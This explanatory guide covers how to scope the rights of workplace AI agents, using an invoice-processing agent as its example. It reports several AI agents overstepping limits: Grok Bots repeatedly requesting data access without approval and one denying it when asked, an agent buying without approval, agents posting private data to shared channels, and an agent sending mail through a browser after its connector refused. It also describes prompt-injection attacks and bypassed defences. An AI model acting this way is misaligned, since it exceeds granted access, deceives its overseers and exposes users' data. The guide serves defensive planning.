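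The agent searches the drive and finds a spreadsheet of salaries. The drive checks the agent's account, which has permission, and returns the file. The agent attaches it to the draft budget. The junior employee now has everybody's salary, although she didn't guess a password and may not have known that the file existed. The drive's log shows the agent reading a payroll file, as it does every month for the headcount report, so only the conversation history connects this reading to her.

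Computer scientists call this the confused deputy problem, in which a program with broad rights uses them on behalf of someone with narrower rights. Norm Hardy named the problem in a 1988 paper about a compiler, a program that turns source code into software. The compiler had permission to write to a directory that also held billing records. A user who had no access to the billing file gave its name as the place to save some output, and the compiler overwrote the records.

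A programmer could fix Hardy's compiler by changing how it checked file names, but telling a language model not to share salaries with junior staff works only if the model recognises a salary file and correctly judges who is asking. It is better to remove the shared agent's access to the payroll folder and give the human-resources manager a separate agent that has it. In general, a shared agent with its own account should have access only to what everyone who can instruct it is allowed to see. This is easy to arrange for an accounts team of four, but an agent that all 120 employees can use will be limited to little more than the staff handbook.

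The invoice agent has a similar problem even if only the accounts team can instruct it. If a prompt injection in an invoice leads the agent to change bank details, the supplier has used the agent's rights just as the junior employee did. Borrowed rights would not prevent this, because the supplier never signs in and has no rights to borrow. To prevent it, the agent's account must lack the right to change bank details.

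### Recording both the person and the agent

The salary case would be much easier to investigate if the log entry named both the junior employee and the agent. OAuth, the standard behind most connector approvals, has an extension for this called token exchange, defined in RFC 8693 (2020). In the salary case, it would work as follows.

1. The employee signs in to the agent product, which receives a token that identifies her.
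2. When the agent needs the shared drive, the product sends two tokens to the firm's authorisation server, the system that issues tokens. The subject token identifies the employee, and the actor token identifies the agent. The request also names the drive and the operations the agent needs.
3. The authorisation server checks both tokens and the firm's rules about whether this agent may act for this employee. If they allow it, the server issues a new token for the drive.
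4. The drive finds both names in the new token. It applies the employee's rights, refuses to open the payroll folder and can record both names in its log.

The central part of the new token might look like this, with "sub" for the subject and "act" for the actor:

```
{
  "sub": "junior.employee@firm.example",
  "act": { "sub": "office-agent" },
  "aud": "shared-drive",
  "scope": "files.read"
}
```

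The standard leaves some important choices to whoever sets up the system. A cautious firm would let the agent open a file only if both it and the employee have the right to, so that the agent doesn't get a director's full access whenever a director asks it something. The standard also permits tokens without the "act" entry. Given such a token, the drive treats the agent as the employee and logs only her name. A vendor can therefore truthfully claim to support token exchange even if its product leaves the agent out of the log.

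Choosing an account is harder when agents call other agents. RFC 8693 allows a token to list earlier actors inside the current one, but only for information. An application that follows the standard decides access based on the subject and the current actor. WorkOS, which sells sign-in software, notes that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) regards such chains as an open question. WorkOS advises companies that depend on them to expect to be among the first to do so.

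NIST has not yet produced guidance on agent identity that a firm could follow. In February 2026 its cybersecurity centre published a concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, which asked for advice on a project to apply existing identity standards to agents. The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to an Identiverse conference listing, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, which describes the demonstration project as still planned. According to NIST's project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, the agency has since released a summary of the comments and opened an online resource hub, and it now reviews feedback on a rolling basis. For now, a buyer has to compare vendors' claims with the published standards and with log entries.

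### Whether the website allows the agent

A website's owner may not accept agents, even when the account they use has the right permissions. Amazon and Perplexity have been in court over this since November 2025. Perplexity's browser, Comet, includes an assistant that can log in to a customer's Amazon account and place orders. Amazon alleged that the assistant did this without identifying itself as an AI agent and in breach of Amazon's terms of service, according to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026). Amazon sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal anti-hacking law, and a similar California law.

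Amazon argued that a customer's permission is not enough, because Amazon owns the computers and had told Perplexity to stop. It relied on Facebook v. Power Ventures, in which a company that collected people's social media accounts in one place was liable even though its users had agreed to the access. EMARKETER's *AI shopping agents may be harder to shut out of ecommerce sites* lists the practical harms Amazon described, which were a worse shopping experience, privacy weaknesses and the work of filtering out AI traffic before charging advertisers. On 9 March 2026 a district court sided with Amazon and temporarily barred Perplexity's assistant from the site.

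Perplexity replied that the customer is entitled to use her own account with software of her choice. It compared the assistant to Apple's Safari browser filling in an address at checkout. Amazon answered that Perplexity itself had likened the assistant to an efficient human shopper. The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools* reports that Perplexity also questioned Amazon's motives, saying agents "don't have eyeballs" for its advertising. The Knight First Amendment Institute and the American Civil Liberties Union urged the appeals court to reject Amazon's broad reading of the hacking laws.

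On 4 August the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, lifted the ban. The judges treated the assistant as a tool and the customer as the person who accesses Amazon's computers, Rijo (2026) reports in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*. The ruling decided only the temporary ban and sent the case back to the district court. Amazon asked the full court to reconsider, but on 10 September the court refused to restore the ban, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

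The decision gives a persistent agent less protection than it gives Comet. Comet runs on the customer's machine, sends screenshots to Perplexity and receives instructions back. Perplexity's servers never connect to Amazon's. A dot or Duet opens websites from a computer in a data centre, so a court could decide that the vendor is accessing the site. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) describes the holding as one "on the facts presented".

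The court also did not rule that a customer's permission overrides a website's rules. Rijo notes that Amazon can still set conditions in its terms of service. If it is the user who accesses the site, the user may also be responsible for breaking those terms. A firm could lose its account with a supplier because an employee sent an agent to a portal that prohibits agents.

The invoice agent mostly avoids this question because it works through connectors to the mailbox and the accounting system. The firm should still check that both services' terms allow unattended use. If a supplier publishes its invoices only on its website, a clerk can download them and send them to the invoice mailbox, unless the supplier agrees in writing to let the agent use the site.

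### The account for the invoice agent

The invoice agent should have its own account in the mail system and the accounting system. Most of its work starts when mail arrives, with no user present whose permissions it could use. Using the clerk's account would give the agent access to her other work and make the process depend on her staying in the job. An approver's account would be worse, because the agent could approve its own drafts. Accounting controls normally rely on one person preparing an entry and another approving it, but the log would show the same name for both.

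The new account needs read access to the invoice mailbox, purchase orders and supplier records, and permission to create drafts. It should not be able to release payments or change bank details, both of which the job definition explicitly excludes. Only accounts payable team members who already have access to all of this material should be able to instruct the agent. A manager elsewhere who wants to know what the firm pays a supplier can ask the team rather than the agent.

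If the firm has ChatGPT Enterprise, it can create the account itself and put it behind a team task's shared connection, without waiting for specialist dots. It should not reuse an account that other automations share, because the log would not show which one acted. The separate account may require an extra licence, and somebody has to renew its credentials before they expire. If the accounting system can't provide a separate account, the firm can use the clerk's account with a narrow scope for a short trial, provided someone else approves every draft.

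Before the agent handles real invoices, the head of accounts payable should send it a test invoice and look at the logs in both systems. The draft entry should carry the agent's name. She should then ask a colleague to change the task's instructions and check that she can find out who changed them.

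## Granting connector rights

The invoice agent now has its own accounts in the mail and accounting systems, but the firm still has to decide what each connector may do there. The firm makes much of that decision on a consent screen. Most people approve this screen in a few seconds and never see it again, but the agent uses the permissions they granted on every run.

### From the consent screen to a draft entry

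With OAuth, the standard behind most connector approvals, the process for the invoice agent would go roughly as follows.

1. The administrator selects the accounting system in the agent product. The product opens the accounting system's sign-in page and passes it a list of the scopes it wants.
2. The administrator signs in with the agent's account, reads the list and approves it. The accounting system sends the product a one-time code.
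3. The product exchanges the code for an access token, which often lasts about an hour, and usually a refresh token, which lasts much longer. It uses the refresh token to obtain new access tokens without asking anybody.
4. An invoice arrives. The model reads it and proposes a tool call, which is a structured request such as "create a draft entry" with a supplier, an order number and an amount. Each tool is one operation that the connector offers the model.
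5. The agent product checks that the administrator has enabled the tool and that the action rule allows the call. It then adds the access token and sends the request.
6. The accounting system checks that the token is valid, that its scope covers the operation and that the agent's account has the necessary role. It saves the draft or returns an error.

The model normally has no access to the token, so an instruction hidden in an invoice can't easily make the model reveal it. But an attacker doesn't need the token, because the product attaches it to any request that passes the checks, including one prompted by the hidden instruction.

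Short-lived access tokens limit what a thief can do with a stolen one, but they don't stop a forgotten agent, because the product keeps renewing its tokens. Slack's Enterprise customers can require apps to replace their tokens regularly and can cancel refresh tokens unused for 30 days, according to Slack's *Set organization-level policies for apps*. Canceling unused tokens removes access for idle connectors, but an agent that checks Slack every morning keeps its connection active even if nobody reads its reports.

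### What each limit can and cannot stop

A firm can limit a right in the application, in its administrator policies or in the agent product. OpenAI treats the application's approval, the scopes and ChatGPT's own action settings as separate checks. Approving a scope does not switch on an action in ChatGPT, and the scope stays approved if the action is later switched off.

| Limit | What it can do for the invoice agent | What it cannot stop |
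|---|---|---|
| Application scope and account role | Make the accounting system refuse any request to release a payment | A wrong draft, because the agent may create drafts |
| Administrator policy | Keep a connector or some of its tools switched off | Misuse of a tool that is on, or a visit to the same application through a browser |
| Action rule in the agent product | Hold an action until a person approves it | Requests from another product that has its own token |

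The application's own limit is the most dependable because it still works if the agent product has a fault. The other two matter most where the application has no limit that is narrow enough.

OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* explains that changing an action rule neither disconnects an app nor revokes access the user has already granted. If the clerk becomes worried and sets her agent to ask before every action, its token still works. To end the access, she has to disconnect the account, and she may also need to remove the connection in the other application.

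Connectors can gain new abilities after approval. In ChatGPT, an administrator can decide in advance whether to enable all new actions in an app, only new read actions or none. The invoice agent should have no new actions enabled in advance, so that an update can't give it a payment tool. This setting applies only to actions that OpenAI adds later, and some apps don't offer it.

Synced data is another gap in access controls. For some applications, ChatGPT can search an indexed copy of the firm's content as well as send live requests. OpenAI notes that restricting live actions may not limit what ChatGPT retrieves from the copy, and that choosing which folders to copy may not limit live actions. An administrator who turns off live reading in Google Drive may therefore still find Drive content in ChatGPT's answers.

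According to OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview*, the data that a team's shared agent can reach in practice depends on the source application's permissions, the scopes, the enabled connectors and the account in use. By default, a person must approve any action that writes to an application, but the agent's author can change that. An administrator who approved the agent relying on this default should check whether the author has kept it.

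### Sorting rights by what they can do

Consent screens list rights in each application's own words, which makes the rights hard to compare. Sorting them into seven classes by the consequences of an agent's mistake makes this easier.

| Class | Example in accounts work | Consequence of a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Read | Open an invoice | The agent holds information that it may later disclose |
| Draft | Prepare a ledger entry | A person can discard it |
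| Change | Edit a supplier's record | Colleagues and later runs rely on the wrong value |
| Send or publish | Email a supplier, post in a team channel | Nobody can take the information back from people who have read it |
| Pay | Release a payment | The bank may be unable to recover the money |
| Delete | Remove an invoice | The firm needs a backup, and somebody has to notice the loss |
| Administer | Add a user, widen an account's access | Other people, or the agent itself, can do more than the firm decided |

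An operation can belong in a stricter class than its name suggests. Editing a supplier's bank details changes a record, but it also determines where the next payment goes, so the firm should treat it as a payment right. Sharing a file with an outside address changes a setting, but it also publishes the file. Adding a mailbox rule that forwards incoming mail is a single change, but it sends out every later message.

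Sending and publishing need their own class because even a correct answer can do harm if the wrong people see it. An engineer at Meta used an internal agent to analyse a colleague's question on a company forum. The agent posted its reply publicly, although only the engineer was supposed to see it, according to Slashdot's *Rogue AI Triggers Serious Security Incident At Meta*, which quotes The Verge. The advice was also wrong, and an employee who followed it briefly exposed sensitive data. If the agent had been able to draft but not post, the engineer could have checked the advice first.

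An agent may be able to spend money through accounts that nobody thought to check. In Mint's *Personal AI agents are great—until they share your bank statement*, Annica Benning, a communications professional in San Francisco, describes using an agent from the start-up Instinct that sent her an approval link for anything it bought with a credit card. It bought a bikini without her approval, which she believes was possible because the purchase used store credit. Firms have similar balances in supplier credits, prepaid accounts and advertising budgets, and refusing the agent a bank connector doesn't protect them.

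### When the available scope is wider than the job

Even when an administrator knows exactly which rights an agent needs, the application may not offer them separately. The scopes below come from the developer documentation of Google, Microsoft and Slack.

| Application | Scope | What it permits | Problem for a narrow job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gmail | `gmail.compose` | Managing drafts and sending mail | There is no scope for drafts alone |
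| Gmail | `gmail.modify` | Reading, labelling, sending and moving mail to the bin | An agent that only labels mail could also send it |
| Outlook | `Mail.ReadWrite` | Reading, drafting, editing and deleting mail, but not sending it | An agent that drafts could also delete |
| Google Drive | `drive.readonly` | Reading every file the account can open | There is no scope for a single folder |
| Google Drive | `drive.file` | Using files that the app created or that a user selected for it | Someone must select each new file, which defeats overnight work |
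| Slack | `chat:write` | Posting in conversations that the app or user can post in | A question to one colleague needs the same scope as a post to a large channel |

A firm that wants an agent to draft replies but never send them must therefore enforce that rule differently in Outlook and Gmail. In Outlook, the administrator can leave out the separate sending scope, `Mail.Send`, and Microsoft's servers will block any attempt to send. In Gmail, the drafting scope already includes sending, so the firm must rely on a limit inside the agent product.

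Products can bundle access further. According to OpenAI, ChatGPT no longer lists separate apps for Google Docs, Sheets and Slides, and users reach all three through the Google Drive app. Individual actions can still be switched off there, but someone has to do it. OpenAI's connector for Apple's Messages app needs much broader access. To search conversations and send replies, it requires Full Disk Access on the user's Mac, according to Engadget's *ChatGPT on Mac can now read and respond to Apple iMessages*. That setting also covers a great deal of data unrelated to messages. An employee who wants help with one group chat should probably do without the connector.

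Accounting systems can also have coarse permissions. QuickBooks Online has long offered a single accounting scope that covers both reading and writing. If the invoice agent had such a scope, the account's role and the agent product would have to keep drafts separate from everything else.

#### A dedicated mailbox or folder

The easiest remedy is often to reduce what the account contains. Letting an agent read a whole mailbox is harmless enough if the mailbox holds only invoices. The firm in the example already has an invoice mailbox, so the agent's account should be able to open only that one. Staff should also stop using the invoice address to register for supplier websites, because the agent would be able to read any password-reset links sent there.

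To limit an agent to one folder, the administrator creates an account for the agent, shares the folder with that account and grants the Drive scope. The scope covers every file the account can open, which includes any files that staff have shared with everyone in the company. The administrator should then sign in as the agent and search for a common word such as "budget" to check for these files.

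#### An intermediary service

If neither the scope nor the account's role is narrow enough, the firm can put a small service between the agent and the application. The service holds the broad token and lets the agent call only a short list of operations. The invoice agent, for example, might be able to read an order, read a supplier's record, and create a draft entry or batch. The service would have no operation for approving an entry or editing bank details, so a request for either would fail before it reached the accounting system.

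NewCore, a security company that sells a gateway of this kind, tested one with its own staff. Over five days, two of SpaceXAI's Grok Bots made 31 requests for calendars, email, Slack and other services without their owners' approval, according to Cybernews' *Grok Bot kept trying to access company data*. One owner turned down the bot's offers of recurring work four times in an afternoon, but the requests began again the next morning. The gateway refused any request that the owner did not approve within three minutes, so none of the 31 reached the data. When an employee asked about the activity, the bot denied it.

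NewCore has an obvious interest in the result, but the bots' maker confirmed that a background check-in feature had caused the requests and has since added a setting to turn the feature off. Heaton (2026), in *Your team's AI assistants are already signed in to work*, adds that all 31 requests were attempts to read. The test shows that a gateway can enforce a limit the agent doesn't follow, but not how the gateway would handle a harmful request that an owner approves by mistake.

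Requiring approval within three minutes would not suit an agent that receives invoices at two in the morning. Its gateway should instead allow only a fixed list of operations. Somebody also has to maintain the gateway and protect its broad token, and the agent can bypass the gateway if it can open the accounting system in a browser. For a firm of 120 people, an accounting system with better roles may be cheaper.

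### Why rights have to be judged together

A prompt injection does little damage if the agent can't act on it. The danger comes from combining rights that look reasonable one at a time. Suppose the invoice agent, which reads documents from strangers and can see what the firm pays every supplier, could also email suppliers. A dishonest supplier could try to use an invoice to make the agent send it a competitor's prices, and every request the agent made would be within its scopes.

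The programmer Simon Willison named this combination the "lethal trifecta" in 2025. Ars Technica's *Grok exfiltrates user data when malicious instructions are encrypted* (2026) reports that in August 2026 researchers showed how to make Microsoft 365 Copilot send out a password from a user's inbox, and that a separate team took user data from Grok. Heaton describes research by the security company Barracuda into phishing emails containing text that is invisible to people but readable by an assistant. In one email, the hidden text was an instruction to add a false priority task, changing a supplier's bank details, to the assistant's summary. That attack would work even on an agent with no right to change anything, if a clerk trusted the summary and made the change herself.

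Email is the obvious way for an agent to send data out, but a web address it opens can also carry data to the website's owner, and a search request can carry data to a connected application. OpenAI's *Data sharing and privacy for apps in ChatGPT* says that an app may receive relevant parts of the conversation and, if memory is on, relevant memories. An agent with permission to "read" from an application run by an unknown company can therefore also send data to that company.

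#### How often injections succeed

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, it published results from a test by the security company Gray Swan that used only strong injection attacks. At least one attack succeeded against Opus 4.5 4.7% of the time with a single attempt, 33.6% with ten attempts, and 63% with a hundred. Opus 4.5 did better than the other models in the comparison.

An attacker can send ten invoices with almost no effort, so the figure for repeated attempts is more relevant than the single-attempt figure. These results are a year old, and later models may resist better. The attacks were also unusually strong, so the results don't predict what share of ordinary malicious emails would succeed.

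Extra defences around the model have also done worse than their inventors reported. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against prompt injection and against jailbreaks, which are attempts to get a model to break its own rules. Most of the original papers had reported that attacks almost never succeeded. Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to each defence, using automated search and human testers, and got past most of the defences more than 90% of the time. A vendor's statement that it blocked every attack in a fixed test set is therefore weak evidence. Buyers should ask whether the attackers knew about the defence and could keep trying.

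OpenAI says its safeguards reduce the risk from injection but don't eliminate it. A firm should choose the agent's rights on the assumption that some injections will work.

#### Meta's Agents Rule of Two

Meta turned this assumption into a design rule in *Agents Rule of Two* (2025). Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

- it processes input that the firm can't trust
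- it has access to sensitive systems or private data
- it can change things or communicate with the outside.

If a job needs all three, a person has to approve the agent's actions, or the firm needs some other reliable check. The rule is useful because an administrator can apply it to a list of connectors without knowing how the model works, and can use it to decide what to remove. For example, a firm could let an agent research suppliers on the open web and send messages if the agent had no access to the firm's records.

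Willison welcomed the rule but objected that two properties can be enough for harm. An agent that reads untrusted text and can change things may do damage without seeing any private data. In accounts work, for example, someone could trick an agent into deleting invoices, even if the agent disclosed no figures. Meta had labelled this combination "safe" in its diagram but changed the label to "lower risk" after his criticism.

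An attack on Cline, an AI coding assistant, shows how much harm changes can cause. In January 2026, an attacker put an instruction in the title of a public report on the project's GitHub page, where an automated AI workflow read it. The attacker then used several other weaknesses to get a malicious package into an official update, according to Krebs on Security (2026). The worst result for users was the tampered update.

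The rule has another weakness for persistent agents because it applies to each session separately. An agent with a memory can read a hostile document on Monday, save a note about it and use the note on Thursday in a session that has different rights. The two sessions together might break the rule even though each one satisfies it. A cautious administrator would count all the rights the agent has across all its sessions.

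Strictly speaking, the invoice agent has all three properties, since it reads strangers' invoices, sees confidential prices and creates entries in the ledger. That is acceptable only because people approve the entries and release the payments, and because the agent has no connector that can send anything outside the firm. Letting it email suppliers would save the clerks some time but remove much of that protection.

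#### Cutting off the way out

OpenAI's optional Lockdown Mode works on the same principle. It limits outgoing network requests that could carry data to an attacker, but it isn't meant to keep injections out of what ChatGPT reads, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI is locking down parts of ChatGPT to reduce data theft risks* (2026). Injected text can therefore still distort an answer. For individuals and small businesses that sign up on their own, the setting also blocks live connectors and all writing through connectors, so an agent could not draft entries while it is on. Organizations with managed workspaces choose which apps and actions remain available.

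OpenAI's advice for those workspaces is useful with or without Lockdown Mode. It recommends against any action, even reading, in an app that the firm doesn't trust. Writing in a trusted app is riskier when many people can see the result or when the administrator can't tell who will see it. By that standard, a draft entry that four accounts staff can open is a much safer output than a post in a company-wide channel. Lockdown Mode is not complete protection. Digital Matters' *ChatGPT Lockdown Mode Bypass and a Claude Dispatch Flaw* (2026) reports that researchers at Check Point found a way around it.

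### Connections that several agents can use

An administrator who assesses all of an agent's rights together can still miss those it gets through other products. Search Engine Journal, citing OpenAI's help pages, reports that the company shares plugin permissions across dots, ChatGPT, ChatGPT Work and Codex. If an employee once connected her mailbox so that ChatGPT could find an old message, her dot can use the same connection. OpenAI's *App Security Whitepaper* adds that customers' software built on the company's APIs can also call apps.

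With sharing, people don't have to approve the same connector four times, and the source application's permissions still apply. But, as with Claude Duet, the agent may work alone with a connection that the user approved for a chat assistant. Tom's Guide recommends checking what is already connected to ChatGPT before adding anything for a dot. Enterprise administrators have more reason to do this now that dots are available by default in their workspaces.

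Rights can combine across agents, as Shane Mac, chief executive of the software company XMTP Labs, found out in October 2026. One of his Grok Bots, "Personal CFO", had read-only access to his bank accounts and was supposed to send him a monthly report. Another, "Chief of Staff", was linked to his company's Slack. Personal CFO's first monthly report appeared in a company Slack channel, with his checking and savings balances and his largest expenses. A colleague alerted him.

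Published accounts differ on how this happened. Heaton, summarising Business Insider's report, says that all of Mac's agents shared the same underlying connections. Mac had told the finance agent to report in a private group called "My Personal Exec Team", and the Slack channel was called "Exec-team". Mint also attributes the mistake to the similar names and quotes Mac as saying that the agent "handled an ambiguous instruction badly". Heute's *KI postet Finanzen von CEO in Firmen-Slack* instead says that the finance agent had no access to Slack but could communicate with the agent that did. It adds that other executives could see the report for about two hours. eWeek's *SpaceXAI's Grok Bot Runs Workplace Tasks on Its Own Cloud Computer* confirms that several bots can exchange context, which makes this version technically plausible too.

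Whichever version is right, read-only access to the bank worked as intended, since no money moved, but it did not control where the balance information went. Giving the agents separate names and jobs did not give them separate access rights. Mac later disconnected his personal accounts, and the Grok Bot team told him it had fixed the problem.

Anyone running two agents under one login should assume that each can access whatever the other can, unless a test shows otherwise. A simple test is to give one agent access to a harmless file and ask the other to summarise it. Mac would have been safer with a separate login for work than with a second bot.

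A filter on the receiving side would probably not have helped him. Slack can scan messages and hide those that match a pattern, but its ready-made rules cover card numbers, national identity numbers, and software passwords or keys, not bank balances. A firm could write its own rule for phrases such as "savings balance", though this would cause some false alarms.

### Controlling who can approve a connector

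These decisions have little effect if any employee can connect an agent to company mail with one click. Microsoft 365, Google Workspace and Slack each let administrators restrict such connections, but they differ in how the restrictions affect existing ones.

#### Microsoft 365

Microsoft controls consent in Entra, the same service that manages staff accounts. Heaton quotes Microsoft's documentation as saying that, by default, a user can allow an app to access their mailbox. The administrator can let users approve any app, approve only low-risk permissions for apps from verified publishers, or approve nothing. Heaton recommends the middle setting for most small firms, together with a workflow that sends other requests to a named person. The administrator then decides which permissions count as low-risk, and reading a mailbox should not be among them.

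A stricter setting affects only future approvals. The administrator can find earlier approvals under each app's permissions in Entra and revoke them individually.

Some connectors need approval for the whole organisation. OpenAI explains that administrators first select Microsoft permissions in ChatGPT, where they can leave out any they don't want and keep the actions that depend on them switched off. On the final Entra screen, they can only accept or cancel the whole request, which may cover several Microsoft apps. If different people manage ChatGPT and Entra, they should agree on the list of permissions before either opens that screen.

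#### Google Workspace

A firm's Google administrators can see which outside apps staff have connected, how many people use each one and which services it reaches. They can also restrict Gmail and Drive to apps the firm trusts. Heaton warns that this restriction cuts off untrusted apps that are already connected. It is therefore effective at removing unknown agents, but it could also stop a tool the sales team uses every day. He suggests reviewing the list of connected apps first.

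#### Slack

By default, members of a Slack Enterprise organisation can install any app in workspaces they belong to. The organisation's owners can require approval for apps across every workspace. Once they do, members can use only approved apps.

The owners can separately limit installations to Slack's own marketplace, restrict what guests can use, and require token rotation. These three policies apply only to installations and updates made afterwards. If an owner turns on token rotation in December because of an agent that somebody installed in October, he still has to review that agent separately, and reinstall or remove it if necessary.

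Consent policies cover only connectors that use a consent screen. Heaton lists other ways to get access, including saved passwords, long-lived access keys and agents that run on an employee's own laptop. He also warns that blocking every connector tends to make people forward work mail to personal accounts, where the firm can't see what happens to it. Answering requests quickly is therefore part of controlling access, because an employee who has to wait six weeks for permission will probably find another way.

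### Rights for the invoice agent

The firm can now list the rights for its invoice agent. This list works only if the accounting system can separate drafting from approving. If it can't, the firm should use an intermediary service or postpone the agent. The agent writes its questions in the team task's results, which the accounts payable team already reviews, so it needs no permission to send mail or post in chat.

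| Right | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Read the invoice mailbox | Grant, for this mailbox only | The invoices arrive there, and the agent has no use for other mail |
| Label, move or delete mail | Refuse | The scopes also allow other actions; the agent can check the ledger to see which invoices it has handled |
| Send mail | Refuse | The job doesn't include writing to suppliers, and an injection could use mail to send prices out |
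| Read purchase orders, the ledger and supplier records | Grant | The agent needs them to match invoices, find duplicates and compare bank details |
| Create draft ledger entries | Grant | This is the main output, and a person approves each draft |
| Approve ledger entries | Refuse | Whoever prepares an entry should not approve it |
| Prepare the weekly payment batch | Grant, as a draft | A person can still correct it before any money moves |
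| Release payments or connect to the bank | Refuse | The firm may not recover a wrong payment |
| Edit supplier records | Refuse | A change of bank details would redirect a payment that looks correct |
| Delete ledger entries or drafts | Refuse | A clerk can remove a faulty draft, and the firm keeps a record of the mistake |
| Use shared drives or team chat | Refuse | Neither is among the job's inputs or outputs, and both would widen what the agent can read or disclose |
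| Manage users, connectors or its own rights | Refuse | The agent could otherwise undo every refusal in this table |

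## Setting up the agent's computer

The refusals in that table apply only to the invoice agent's connectors. The agent also works on a computer, usually with a browser that can often open the same mailbox and accounting system without using the connectors. The firm therefore also has to decide what the computer may do.

### What happens on the computer during one task

The agent's computer is either a virtual machine, which behaves like a complete PC, or a container, which shares the operating system of the machine it runs on. It has files, a browser, a network connection and a shell, a program that runs typed commands.

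*From model to agent* (Xu, Zhang and Arunachalam, 2026) describes how this works in the containers OpenAI offers software developers. Other products differ in detail, but an invoice that arrives at two in the morning would go through roughly the same loop.

1. The agent product saves the attached PDF in the file system and gives the model its instructions and a list of tools.
2. The model proposes a command, such as extracting the text from the PDF. It can't run the command itself.
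3. The product runs the command on the agent's computer and returns the output to the model.
4. The model reads the output and proposes another command, perhaps a calculation to check that the lines add up to the total. This repeats until the model has what it needs.
5. The model proposes a draft entry, and the product sends the request through the accounting connector.
6. The model reports the result without proposing anything further, and the run ends.

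In OpenAI's containers, the model also limits how much output each command may return. If there is more, the product keeps the beginning and the end and marks the gap. This keeps long output from crowding out useful information, but a supplier's 60-page statement could lose most of its pages. Xu and colleagues recommend keeping large inputs in files or a small database and letting the model look up what it needs. The invoice agent should search a long statement for the order number instead of printing the whole document.

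### What stays on the computer afterwards

If the product discards the container after each task, it deletes the contents too. A persistent agent usually keeps its computer, so its files and any programs it has installed stay there until somebody deletes them or resets the machine. After three months the invoice agent could have copies of about 1,200 invoices, many with bank details, outside the firm's own systems. Old working files can also cause errors. If the agent wrote a short program in January to calculate sales tax and the rate changes in March, the agent may keep using the old rate.

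Sign-ins can last too. When someone signs in to a website, the site gives the browser a cookie, a short piece of text that the browser sends with later requests so that the site recognises it. OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*, which covers the browser in ChatGPT Work, says that a sign-in carries over to future tasks until it expires. This browser keeps its own cookies and doesn't use the ones on the user's laptop. But a session cookie is enough to get into an account without the password or the second factor, according to Notebookcheck. If the clerk types a security code on Monday, the agent might still have an open session on Friday night.

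### Four places to run an agent

| Arrangement | Example | What a mistake can reach |
|---|---|---|
| A cloud computer for each agent | Dots | That agent's files, its connected applications and the sites it is signed in to |
| One cloud computer for several agents | Grok Bot | The files, browser sessions and logins of all the user's agents |
| A Windows PC in the cloud, managed by the firm | Windows 365 for Agents | The programs on that PC and whatever its account can open elsewhere |
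| The user's own machine | OpenClaw, Perplexity's Personal Computer | Potentially everything the user can open there, including personal files and sites where she is already signed in |

Each dot has its own isolated virtual machine, according to *OpenAI announces ChatGPT Dots* in Tom's Guide. If a dot deletes its working folder, the user's other dots still have theirs. This isolation doesn't cover connected applications, where two dots may use the same permissions.

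With Grok Bot, by contrast, all the bots on one person's account share a computer, files, browser sessions and logins, and SpaceXAI warns customers in its documentation not to treat separate bots as a security boundary, according to Digital Matters' *What Is Grok Bot?* (2026). If one bot signs in to the payroll website, another bot meant only to book meeting rooms can use that session. The product comes with accounts for Cursor, a coding tool owned by SpaceX. On the self-serve Teams plan, every member has Grok Bot and an administrator can't turn it off. Only Enterprise customers get network controls, enforced review and audit logs. A firm on the Teams plan would have to rely on staff to keep sensitive logins off the shared computer.

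Windows 365 for Agents gives an agent a Cloud PC, which is a Windows machine in Microsoft's data centres. It is mainly useful for older programs that have no interface for a connector, which the agent has to operate through the screen as a person would. TechRadar reports that companies manage these PCs through Entra and Intune, Microsoft's service for configuring staff devices, so an IT department can apply rules it already knows how to write. But when an agent clicks through an old accounting program, no connector scope limits what it can do. If the program has only one type of user account, the agent can use every function in it.

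An agent on the user's own machine can do the most damage. Running OpenClaw on a spare computer protects the files on the main one, but the spare machine may still be able to reach other devices on the office or home network. Agent products that control an ordinary desktop carry the same risk. OpenAI says users can let ChatGPT's desktop app work in their regular Chrome browser, including on sites where they are already signed in, or read an internal dashboard there. The app also has a built-in browser that OpenAI says keeps its own browser state, so it is the better choice for tasks that don't need the user's accounts.

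OpenAI says it runs its own OpenClaw-style agents with sandboxing (restrictions on what a program can access), automatic review, separate identities and monitoring. It doesn't rely on a spare machine for them.

### Using a password without showing it to the model

Products can keep passwords away from the model, as they do with connector tokens, so that a prompt injection can't make it reveal them.

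In ChatGPT's cloud browser, the agent stops at a sign-in page and the user enters her details in a secure form, which sends them directly to the remote browser. ChatGPT doesn't store them. Before the form appears, a second model checks the request for signs of phishing, and the user can inspect the address and the live page. A dot can use logins saved in the user's 1Password vault or ChatGPT's own password manager. For payments, OpenAI's Wallet similarly hides the card details from both the dot and the shop.

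Software that connects without a sign-in page usually needs a secret key. In the containers that Xu and colleagues describe, the model receives only a placeholder. Requests from the container pass through a proxy, a checkpoint outside it, which replaces the placeholder with the real key if the destination is approved. If a prompt injection made the agent send the key to an attacker's website, the attacker would get only the useless placeholder. Dust, which sells workplace agents, also limits each secret to a list of allowed domains. Its administrators can replace or delete a saved secret but can't view it.

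These methods prevent the agent from leaking the password, but they don't limit what it can do once it is signed in. It can generally read and send messages, export the account's data and change its settings. Some sites ask for the password again before a sensitive change, but many don't. Dots leave password changes to the user, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI just launched Dots*. That keeps an agent from locking the user out by changing the password, but it doesn't keep the agent from sending a bad email.

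A website may not detect that an agent is using it. Fingerprint's *How to Detect ChatGPT Dots* explains that dots sign their web requests so that a site can verify they came from OpenAI, but the site has to check for the signature. If it doesn't, the agent looks like an ordinary customer using her own account. Fingerprint sells detection software, so it has a reason to emphasise the difficulty. Even so, a firm shouldn't expect a supplier's website to log the clerk's actions separately from her agent's.

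### How a browser gets around a connector's limits

Suppose an administrator has connected an agent to Outlook without giving it permission to send mail, so Microsoft's servers refuse when it tries. The agent then opens Outlook's website in its browser, where the clerk signed in last week to help it find an attachment, and sends the message from there.

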